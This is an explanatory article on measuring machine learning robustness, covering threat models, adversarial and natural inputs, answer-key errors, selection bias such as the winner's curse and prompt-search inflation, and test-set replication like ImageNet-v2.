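# Evaluating model robustness across natural inputs, adversarial inputs and alternative ground truths

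## What is being tested: inputs, correct answers and the choice of cases

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs or surroundings change. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a chest X-ray into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a photograph into the name of an animal, or a maths question into a number. To find out how robust a model is, people run it on a set of test cases and count how often its answer is right. Each case consists of an input and the answer that somebody recorded as correct.

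Somebody has to choose the test cases, the answers recorded as correct, any tampering that the model has to withstand, and which scores to publish. If these choices depend on how the model did at first, a fragile model can get an excellent score.

Suppose a company has built a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Before a sales meeting, an engineer runs it on 200 X-rays from one hospital. It gets 170 right, and the engineer picks 20 of those for the demonstration. At the meeting the model gets all 20 right. When a visitor asks about poor images, the engineer brightens a few of them, and the answers stay the same. Nobody has told the visitors anything false, but the model always gives the same answer for the same image, so the perfect score was certain before the meeting began. The engineer does not show the 30 X-rays that the model got wrong, which a hospital would most want to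 see.

### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that robustness is a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The everyday use of "robust" to describe one thing by itself, such as a coffee machine that generally works, is in their view too vague to test. A full statement names the target and the modifier, and also gives a domain (which changes to the modifier count) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). For the X-ray model, the target might be its accuracy, the modifier the hospital's equipment, the domain any scanner now on sale, and the tolerance a loss of two percentage points.

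An outsider can check a robustness claim based on a test score only if it specifies the model, the set of inputs, the answer key and the scoring rule. The answer key is the list of recorded answers that the scorer compares with the model's. For example, a claim could state that version 3 of a model gives the right answer on at least 83% of all adult chest X-rays from three named hospitals in March, judged against the agreed reading of two radiologists. An outsider could not check the claim "Our model is robust to poor image quality", because it doesn't specify the inputs, the answer key or the scoring rule.

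The description of the model has to include its settings. An X-ray model usually produces a probability, and someone decides whether 30% or 50% is enough to report pneumonia. The same network gives different answers with different cut-offs, so a test should treat each version as a separate model. The wording of a language model's instructions is also a setting, because changing it can change the answers.

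The scoring rule can matter as much as the model. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 95% accurate but misses every sick patient. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in bone marrow samples, where the cells that decide a cancer diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15 percent of the total. A better rule would report the share of those cells that the model finds. The amount of error to tolerate also depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would tolerate far less error in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

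### Natural inputs, adversarial inputs and threat models

A natural input is one that arises in ordinary use or collection and that nobody made to cause an error. It can still be hard for a model, like a phone photograph in which a dog at dusk is a dark smudge, and it can be unlike anything in the model's training data. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, where the lighting in the room, the resolution of the camera or the mix of patients might change. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Using the model can also cause one. If a hospital uses it to decide who gets treated first, some patients may start going elsewhere, and the remaining patients then differ from the population the model was trained on.

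An adversarial input is one that someone created or searched for to make a model fail. For example, someone might adjust the pixels of the dog photograph, by amounts too small to notice, until the model classifies it as a toaster. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly wider definition that includes any input someone designed to force an error, whether or not it began as an ordinary one.

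Natural and adversarial inputs differ in their origin, though they can look identical. A blurred X-ray is a natural input if the patient moved, and an adversarial input if someone tried 500 different blurs and kept the one that fooled the model. We can learn something about how often the model will fail in a clinic from the natural input, but from the adversarial one we learn only that a failure exists.

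This is why the two kinds need different scores. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that for naturally shifted text one can use ordinary accuracy and see how far it drops. Accuracy on a set of successful attacks against the same model would be meaningless, because the set contains only items the model got wrong. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempted cases on which the attack makes the model fail. Some researchers calculate this rate using only the cases that the model got right before the attack, while others use all of them.

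An attack success rate also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For a maths question, the attacker might want any wrong number, see only the model's final answers, and be allowed to add one irrelevant sentence. If the attacker could also change the numbers in the question, the test would be meaningless, because the right answer would change too. For images, researchers often write the limit as $D(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the altered version, $D$ measures the distance between them and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. One common choice of $D$ lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$, on the assumption that such small changes can't turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else. A limit on the size of the change doesn't suit every task. For example, someone who writes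 a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old rule in cryptography. Attack success rates from different threat models should not be ranked together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training and a visible patch that degrades performance in use, whose success rates measure different risks.

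### Average performance and worst-case performance

Write $f$ for the model, $y$ for the recorded answer and $L$ for the penalty, which in the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Average-case performance over natural inputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

the mean penalty over cases as they come. Worst-case performance is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

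The second formula also averages over cases, but it scores each case under the most damaging change the threat model allows. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, subtracting the first formula's value from 1 gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered cases the model gets right. Subtracting the second formula's value from 1 gives robust accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right both unaltered and under every allowed change.

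Average accuracy is easy to estimate, usually from a few hundred or a few thousand random cases. Worst-case accuracy, also called robust accuracy, is usually intractable to compute because nobody can try every permitted change to an image. Testers instead run an attack and hope that it finds a change close to the worst one. If it doesn't, the measured robust accuracy is too high, and a better attack can only lower it.

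Whether average or worst-case performance matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know how many cases of pneumonia the X-ray model will miss next year needs the average over its own patients and scanners. Freiesleben and Grote similarly note that attacks can be irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus, while warding them off may be pivotal for a self-driving car. The worst case matters for a spam filter because spammers will keep trying until something gets through. It might also matter for the X-ray model if, say, a clinic could earn money by making healthy lungs look ill.

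Worst-case testing can be worthwhile even when nobody is attacking the system. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so they would almost never distinguish this system from one that never fails. A determined adversary's failure to break the system is much stronger evidence of reliability. Li and colleagues also make the case for worst-case testing of systems whose failures could be devastating, and of systems used so widely that they meet situations nobody foresaw. Their example is Facebook's translation software, which once translated an Arabic "good morning" as a call to attack, and police arrested the man who had posted it.

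The objection to testing with attacks is that they may find inputs that would almost never occur. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that altered text can be so unlike what people write that performance on it poorly predicts performance in use. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats very well, but they think a model that fails under those limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That seems a fair defence of the test where real attackers exist. It doesn't help the hospital forecast missed cases, since a model can have low robust accuracy and still rarely go wrong on ordinary patients.

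### Ground truth and the answer key

So far, we have treated the recorded answer $y$ as correct, but it can be wrong. The ground truth is the correct answer to a case, while the answer key is what somebody wrote down. For the question "What is 17 times 24?" the ground truth is 408. If a typist entered 418 in the key, a model that answers 408 loses a point, and one that answers 418 gains a point. Many papers use "ground truth" for the recorded answers themselves, which makes such errors hard to describe. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to say "reference standard" instead, on the grounds that "ground truth" suggests a certainty that medical labels often lack.

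For an X-ray, the ground truth is whether the patient had pneumonia. This may be unknown, so a hospital has to choose a substitute. The primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists several for medical images: microscopic examination of tissue, a follow-up examination, a different type of scan, or what eventually happened to the patient. If none of these is available, labels can come from one or more human readers, expert or novice, or from software that extracts them from written reports. These sources won't always agree, and radiologists differ from one another and sometimes from their own earlier readings. An alternative ground truth is another defensible set of answers for the same cases, such as a second radiologist's labels for the same 200 X-rays.

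Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and hold that every ground truth is a human construction, one of many that people could have made. They cite a widely used data set of mushrooms, whose makers took the labels from a field guide and labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous". That is safe for foragers, but the data set no longer shows which mushrooms were unknown, so a model that calls one of them edible is counted as wrong even if the mushroom is edible. The thesis is close to true for X-rays but too strong for multiplication, where the only open choice is whether to accept an answer written as "408.0". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues similarly that it may be reasonable to assume one shared answer for handwritten digits, but that people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may each have a coherent reading of it.

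A high score therefore means that the model agrees with a particular answer key. According to Gitau, it shows agreement with one consensus, averaged over one sample, under one set of recording conditions. *TRIAGE*, a work on evaluating clinical AI, warns that if doctors have long underdiagnosed some group of patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate on that group. It recommends checking whether results hold under other assumptions about the labels. Högberg and colleagues likewise want researchers to build several ground truths for a problem and compare the scores.

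### Where the first result can get in

Selection on the first result means keeping or dropping something according to how it first scored. It can enter a test at five points:

1. the choice of cases
2. the choice of model or prompt
3. the choice of attack
4. the choice of answer key
5. the choice of what to publish

Each of them requires choices, most of which are harmless. For example, the X-ray company may leave out children because the model is for adults. The important question is whether an item would still be in the test if the model had scored differently on it.

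The sales demonstration fails that question at the first point. So does a less obvious version, in which the company looks through the model's errors, decides that many of those X-rays were too blurry to be fair, and removes them without checking whether the X-rays the model got right were blurry too. Selection can also make a model look worse than it is, as when a critic collects only the images it got wrong. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of those errors will disappear on a second try. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to state their criteria for including and excluding cases, and to report how many they included and excluded.

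At the second point, the company trains 30 versions of the model, runs all of them on the same 200 X-rays and reports the best. That version is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score, an effect known as the winner's curse. Trying 30 wordings of a prompt on a language model and reporting the best will have the same effect, without any retraining.

A poor choice of attack is easier to miss, because running any attack looks diligent. A company might download a well-known attack, find that the model survives it, and stop testing. Carlini and colleagues object that existing attacks, with their default settings, were developed against existing defences, and that there is a good chance they will work badly against a new one. They want the people who built the defence to try as hard as they can to break it. The company could also choose its threat model only after seeing which attacks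 fail.

The answer key can also inflate the model's score. If three radiologists have read the X-rays, the company can score the model against whichever radiologist the model agrees with most. Or it can ask an expert to recheck only the cases that the model got "wrong". Some of those will turn out to be mistakes in the key, and the company will be right to correct them, which will raise the score. But nobody has looked for cases where the model and the key were both wrong, so no correction can lower the score.

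Finally, the company tests at six hospitals and publishes the four best results. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to fix their hypothesis in advance to limit this, but one company's restraint doesn't prevent selection across companies. If twenty companies each run one honest test and only those pleased with their results publish, the published results will still mislead readers.

The choices also multiply. With 30 versions of the model, three radiologists' readings and six hospitals, the company has 540 scores to pick from, even without adversarial inputs. Fixing the list of X-rays in advance would address the first point, but the company could still pick from all 540 scores.

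## Statistical theory: what choosing by first results does to a score

Choosing by first results distorts a score by an amount that depends on how much chance affected those results. In simple cases, we can calculate the distortion exactly.

### Choosing the cases

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 500 are easy and 500 are hard. It answers each easy question correctly with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.5. On average, it answers 450 easy and 250 hard questions correctly, for an accuracy of 70%.

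Now run it again with nothing changed, and look separately at the 700 questions it first got right and the 300 it first got wrong. On average, this happens:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the first run | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Of these, right again | 450 × 0.9 = 405 | 250 × 0.5 = 125 | 530 (75.7%) |
| Wrong on the first run | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Of these, right on the rerun | 50 × 0.9 = 45 | 250 × 0.5 = 125 | 170 (56.7%) |

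The model still gets 700 questions right in total, but its score on the first group has fallen from 100% to 75.7%, and its score on the second has risen from 0% to 56.7%. This is regression to the mean. The first group includes 250 hard questions that the model got right by luck, and it won't get all of them right again.

For the general case, write $p$ for the chance that the model gets a particular case right, $\mu$ for the average of $p$ over all cases, and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. The expected accuracy on a rerun is then

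$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\ \text{ for cases first answered correctly, and}\quad \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}\ \text{ for cases first missed.}$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.7 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.04. If every case is equally hard, $\sigma^2$ is zero and both groups score $\mu$ on the rerun, because the first result carries no information about the case. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, like the X-ray model in the sales demonstration, every $p$ is 0 or 1 and the formulas give 100% and 0%.

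A tester can easily mistake the drop for fragility. Suppose the tester wants to know whether typing errors confuse the model. The tester starts with the 700 questions the model got right, since it can't lose points on questions it already got wrong, and adds a typing error to each. The model now gets 530 right, and the tester reports that typing errors lowered its accuracy by 24 percentage points. In this example the typing errors had no effect, and the whole drop came from choosing questions by their first results.

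The rise is just as easy to mistake for improvement. A developer collects the 300 failures, adds "check your work" to the prompt, finds that the model now gets 170 of them right, and announces that the new prompt fixes more than half of all errors. The old prompt would have done the same on a second try. With the new prompt, the model also gets 170 questions wrong that it used to get right, but the developer doesn't see this because nobody reran those questions.

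Both people could have avoided the mistake by running the changed version on all 1,000 questions. They could also have rerun the unchanged questions as a control. If a change does nothing, about as many answers will go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so it helps to count both.

Real models can be much steadier than the one in my invented example. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, answer 1,001 law questions ten times with each of five prompts. In 11.6% of the question–prompt pairs, it was right on some tries and wrong on others. Two of those runs would therefore differ on at most about 6% of the pairs on average, compared with 34% of the questions in my example. The drop and the rise would be correspondingly smaller.

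The same effect occurs with a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, because a synonym or a slightly different crop can change whether it gets a borderline case right. We can then read $p$ as the share of equally fair versions of a case that the model gets right. If a tester keeps only the cases whose original version the model got right and tries new versions of them, the score will fall even if the new versions are no harder than the originals.

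### Double dipping

Neuroscientists have also argued about this problem. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it "double dipping" to select part of a data set and then analyse that part with the same data. A brain scan typically covers about 100,000 voxels (small cubes of tissue), and researchers often pick out the interesting ones before they look more closely.

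In one of their demonstrations, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged sometimes whether the object was animate and sometimes whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to pick the voxels that responded differently to any two of the conditions. They then trained a simple program on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, a split that looks careful. From the pattern of brain activity, the program identified both the kind of object a person was looking at and the judgement they were making, each with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

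They then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. The random numbers contained no signal, but the researchers had used both halves of the data to pick the voxels, so they had kept the ones in which the two halves happened to agree. When they picked the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that finding was spurious. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

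The same thing can happen in a model test. A developer might look at all the results, delete the cases that seem unfair, and then report the score on a random half of what remains. The split doesn't help, because the developer has already used the results from both halves to decide what to delete.

The distortion is often milder. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a brain region that responded equally to two conditions, A and B, and not at all to a third, D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D. This selection located the region correctly but favoured voxels whose noise happened to be high under A. When they then compared A with B in those voxels, 20 of 100 simulations showed a significant difference at the 5% level, compared with the five or so expected from a sound test.

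To see how common the practice was, they read all 134 papers published in five leading journals in 2008 that used functional MRI brain scans. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the papers (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. A paper's main claim may not depend on the faulty analysis, and the distortion may be small, so they don't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. But they point out that circularity makes results look better and so easier to publish.

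A related error is to group things by their first measurement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes researchers who measure neurons' firing rates before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their first reading, and those that started low seem to have risen. Like the 300 questions that the model first got wrong, these neurons were selected because their first results were low.

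Selecting cases does not bias the final score when the selection is independent of the errors in that score. A developer can therefore select cases using one set of results and report the score from another.

### Scores counted only over cases first answered correctly

Researchers deliberately select by first results when they calculate attack success rates only over the cases a model first got right. They leave out the other cases because the model already fails them without an attack. This is reasonable for studying the attack, but it can mislead people who use the rate to compare models.

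Take two models and 1,000 cases. Model A gets 950 right before the attack, and the attack then breaks 40% of those, or 380. That leaves 570, a robust accuracy of 57%. Model B gets 700 right, and the attack breaks 20% of those, or 140. That leaves 560, or 56%. Judged by attack success rate, B looks twice as robust as A. Judged by how many correct answers survive, A is slightly ahead. The general relation is

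$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

where the attack success rate covers only the cases first answered correctly.

Comparing attack success rates is unfair to A because A is attacked on more cases. Its 250 or more extra cases probably include many borderline ones, where an attack can easily turn a correct answer into a wrong one. B had already failed most of those, so they don't count against it. At the extreme, a model could answer only the easiest 10% of cases correctly, lose none of them to the attack, and have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

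Someone who depends on a model's answers will usually care more about robust accuracy. A security researcher who wants to know how much damage an attack adds may prefer the attack success rate. Readers can calculate robust accuracy from the attack success rate only if the paper also reports clean accuracy.

Randomness in a model's answers complicates both measures. Suppose an "attack" adds a space to the end of each question and has no effect. It would still appear to succeed on 170 of the 700 questions, or 24%, that the model from the start of this section first answered correctly. Measured robust accuracy would be 53%, although the model is 70% accurate with or without the space. If the tester allowed ten tries per question and counted a success if any try produced a wrong answer, the attack would appear to succeed on about 78% of the 700.

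A model that fails at least once in ten tries may well be a problem if real attackers can try ten times, even when the alteration to the question, such as an added space, did not cause the failure. To measure an attack's effect, the tester has to give the model the unaltered questions the same number of times and compare the results.

### Choosing the best model

Now suppose ten models are equally good, and each would get 79% of all possible tasks of some kind right. We test them on 500 tasks, and for the moment we assume that their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is

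$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times0.21}{500}}\approx 1.8\ \text{percentage points.}$$

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 81.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. This error, called the winner's curse, comes entirely from selecting the highest score, since each model's test was unbiased. The excess would be about 1.0 points with two models and about 4.6 with a hundred. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the excess.

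Real models' results aren't independent, because models tend to fail the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy ones, every score goes up, but only the luck that the models don't share affects the ranking. If the results of every pair of models on a task have correlation $\rho$, the excess from picking the winner is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce an excess of 2.8 points to about 2.0.

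The upward bias in the winning score also shrinks when the models differ more in ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with independent results on 500 tasks. When their true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, the winning score was about 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the accuracies were 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won and the bias nearly disappeared.

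On a real leaderboard nobody knows the true accuracies. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the excess by resampling. They start with a table that has one row for each task and one column for each model, and they do the following:

1. Calculate each model's average score over all $N$ tasks.
2. Choose a smaller number of tasks, $m$. They use $N^{0.9}$, rounded down, which turns 500 tasks into 268.
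3. Draw $m$ rows at random, allowing repeats. Each row stays whole, so the models still share easy and hard tasks.
4. Rank the models again on the drawn rows.
5. Take the model that now holds a given rank, such as first, and subtract its score on the full table from its score on the drawn rows.
6. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$.

In symbols, the estimated excess at rank $k$ is

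$$\hat b(k)=\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\hat\tau^{(b)}_{\hat\pi^{(b)}(k)}-\hat\tau_{\hat\pi^{(b)}(k)}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of draws, $\hat\pi^{(b)}(k)$ is the model ranked $k$ in draw $b$, $\hat\tau^{(b)}$ is a score on that draw and $\hat\tau$ is a score on the full table. They subtract $\hat b(k)$ from the published score at that rank.

We treat the full table as the truth and each draw as a benchmark. For each draw, we measure how far the winner's score exceeds its own full-table score, which shows how much luck typically raises a winning score. We draw $m$ tasks, fewer than the full $N$, because the gaps in the full table are partly luck. If two models are equally good but one leads by a point in the table, full-size draws would keep it ahead too often. Smaller draws are noisier, so near-equal models swap places more often, as they would on a new benchmark.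 Multiplying the excess by $\sqrt{m/N}$ scales it back to the noise of the full benchmark.

The method assumes that the list of models is fixed and that the tasks are independent draws from one population. The models' results on a task can be correlated in any way. To prove that the correction removes the main part of the excess, Xu and colleagues also assume that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups, which they acknowledge is an idealisation.

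They applied it to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems from 12 public code repositories. Each of the 173 entries combined a language model with software that lets it work on code. Two entries shared first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is an average over the two tied places, and the estimate for first place alone is 1.12 points.

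The order at the top was also very uncertain. In the resampling, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculated a range of ranks containing at least 80% of its resampled positions. They then went down the leaderboard, adding entries to the top tier as long as all the ranges shared at least one rank, which produced a tier of thirteen entries.

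During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9. Their small size alone doesn't show that those seven were luck. Each rise is the difference between two record scores on the same 500 tasks, and the old record was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels out. A lead of a few tenths of a point on 500 tasks is still weak evidence that one system is better than another, and comparing the new and old leaders task by task would be a better check.

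Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was above one point on seven of them. The two largest corrections were on tests with only 50 tasks. The largest was on a test of how well models follow instructions, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks. The improvement varied by benchmark. The error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.8 to 3.2 on the instruction-following test, while on a test of airline customer service the correction overshot by 1.6 points.

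The correction works better on average than for any single score. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy by 1.41 points on average before the correction and 0.21 after it. The root-mean-square error of a single winning score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the upward bias from selection but not the ordinary noise of a 500-task test.

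The size of the top tier also depends on the assumptions. If problems from the same code repository tend to be easy or hard together, the estimated excess on SWE-bench Verified barely changes, but the top tier shrinks from 13 entries to four. If each range must cover 99% of the resampled positions instead of 80%, the tier grows to 29. I trust the number 13 less than the claim that the leaders' order is uncertain.

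Keeping the test questions secret doesn't remove the winner's curse, which comes from the limited number of tasks. The method uses only the models in the table, so it can't account for variants that a company tested privately and left out.

### Choosing the best prompt

People often improve a language model by searching for a better prompt. A program writes or collects many prompts, tries them on some questions, and keeps the best. It can try a large number of prompts because each one takes little compute to test.

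Zhang and colleagues simulated this with candidates that were all equally good, with a true accuracy of about 59.6%, on 500 questions. The best candidate's score on the questions used to choose it was 1.5 points too high with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with 50. They also compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with three. The one with 50 candidates scored higher 94% of the time, purely because it had more chances of a high score by luck.

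An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is centred on the inflated score. In another of their simulations with 50 equal candidates, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time.

To say how wrong a score is, we first have to say what it is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues propose the performance of the whole procedure of searching and then using the result:

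$$\theta(B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}},\,\hat a(B;D))\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions used in the search, $B$ is the search budget, $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt that the search returns, $W^{\text{new}}$ is a new question, and $\mu$ is the expected score of that prompt on that question. The average is over sets of search questions, the randomness of the search, and new questions. It is the score we would get on average if we ran the search again and used the prompt it returned.

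That is the right quantity for comparing two search methods. A hospital that already has its finished prompt only needs to know how accurate that prompt is on new cases. It can estimate this by testing the prompt once on cases that weren't used to choose it.

Once the search has finished, their method, SIREN, fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions that the search didn't use. It splits the pool into two random halves, scores the prompts on one half, and gives higher-scoring prompts more weight. It then uses the other half to calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores. By default it does this for ten different splits and averages the results. Within each split, the weights and the reported scores come from different questions, so a prompt's lucky results on the first half don't inflate the final score.

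Smooth weights make the statistics easier than picking one winner does. When two prompts are nearly tied, a small change in the questions can switch the winner, and the calculated interval doesn't account for this variation. In the worst simulated case, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when one winner was picked. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

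The drawback of the smooth weights is that a clearly better prompt may get only slightly more weight than a worse one. Zhang and colleagues make each weight proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the prompt's accuracy between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 40% and another 30%, their weights are about 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reported figure is close to a plain average of the two. Few developers would run almost half their queries on a prompt that scores ten points lower.

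The main experiment on SIREN used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models. It covered 176 cases, combining the two subjects with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four budgets. The best prompt's score exceeded the reference value for the smooth rule by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of the reference. The best prompt's score led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether searching had improved on the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

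Most of the gap of one to three points in prompt scores reflects the difference between using the best prompt and using a weighted mixture, rather than inflation from the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was trying to estimate, which for the best prompt's score is how well the chosen prompt would really do. The best prompt's score was off by only 0.22 points on average, and SIREN by 0.24. Both were right about the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases.

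In this experiment, even the simple method used a pool of questions separate from those used in the search, and the only selection on that pool was the choice from a shortlist. The small error therefore doesn't show that it is safe to report a prompt's score on the search questions. The simulations with equal candidates show how much larger the error can be when many prompts are nearly tied.

SIREN also doesn't directly estimate $\theta(B)$, since it takes one finished search as given. To estimate the difference, Zhang and colleagues ran a search on law questions ten times, using five different sets of search questions. The smooth rule from one search scored 0.47 points lower than the average score of the prompts returned by the ten searches. The 95% interval ran from 2.98 points lower to 1.89 points higher, which is too wide to show that the two quantities are close.

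### Using the same test repeatedly

The discussion so far has assumed that someone lists the candidates and picks the best. Developers often look at a score, change the model, test it again on the same cases, and use the new score to decide what to change next. Each score gives them a little information about the correct answers for those cases.

A developer can exploit this without knowing anything about the subject. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, the developer could submit 400 sets of random answers and see the score for each. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, so that every set does slightly better than chance on these questions. A majority vote of the 400 sets on each question then scores about 69%. On new questions, the same voting scheme would score 50%.

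If the developer had picked the best of the 400 random sets, the score would have been only about 55%. Combining information from earlier scores inflates the score far more than choosing from a fixed list, and a correction for the best of 400 would miss most of that inflation. Few developers would do this deliberately, but making small changes for months and keeping whatever raises the score can have a similar effect.

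Two papers from 2015 propose ways to limit how much a test reveals. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues let an analyst check results from the training data against a protected set of cases. The analyst learns only that the two results agree closely or, if they don't, sees the protected set's result with random noise added. In *The ladder*, Blum and Hardt apply a similar idea to competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the same team's previous best by a clear margin, so a team can't learn from tiny differences.

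These methods guard against the worst a developer could do. To study how much ordinary developers actually overfit a public test, researchers have collected new photographs for ImageNet, a heavily used image test.

### Errors that more data from the same source won't fix

All of these corrections account for chance in which test cases were drawn. They would be unnecessary if the test had infinitely many cases from the same source, so they can't fix a problem that would remain in such a test.

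One such problem is an unrepresentative source. If all the X-rays come from one hospital, even a perfect correction gives only the model's accuracy at that hospital, which may differ from its accuracy on images from another hospital's scanners. Xu and colleagues say that the relevance of their corrected scores to real use depends on how representative the benchmark is.

If a real attacker can find more damaging changes to the inputs than the tester did, the measured robust accuracy is too high. Testing more cases will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

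Splitting a test also doesn't correct errors in the answer key, because both halves contain them, so someone has to check the recorded answers. If 4% of those answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96% on each half, however often we split the test.

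## Retesting on newly collected natural inputs

A high score may depend on the particular cases in the test. The most direct way to find out is to collect new cases from the same source, following the original rules for choosing and labelling them, and run the same models on them. Researchers call this replicating a test set. A finished model can't have been tuned to cases that didn't exist when it was built, so its new score won't include any gain that came from selecting models by their scores on the old cases.

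When the score falls, it can be hard to say why. Suppose the X-ray model gets 85% of the old X-rays right and 75% of the new ones. The company may have picked the version that happened to suit the old X-rays. The new X-rays may be harder, perhaps because the hospital now sends its simple cases elsewhere. Or the new sample may just be unlucky. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into these three parts:

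$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{old}}-A^{*}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{tuning to the old test}}+\underbrace{(A^{*}_{\text{old}}-A^{*}_{\text{new}})}_{\text{different kinds of cases}}+\underbrace{(A^{*}_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy on a test, and $A^{*}$ is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited number of cases collected in the same way. A bigger new test shrinks only the last part. We can't separate the first two parts using one model's scores, but comparing many models can help. If years of tuning have inflated scores on the old test, the newest models' scores should be the most inflated and drop the most on the new test.

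### ImageNet-v2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them animals and household objects. For about a decade, researchers compared image models by their accuracy on the same 50,000 validation images, often while they were still adjusting the models. Recht and colleagues rebuilt this test as follows:

1. They collected candidate photos from Flickr, the main source of the originals, and kept to photos uploaded at around the same time.
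2. They showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a category and a grid of 48 photos. The workers selected every photo that showed the category. At least ten workers saw each photo, and each grid included some of the original ImageNet photos.
3. They calculated each photo's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
4. For each category, they drew ten new photos whose selection frequencies were spread in the same way as those of the originals.
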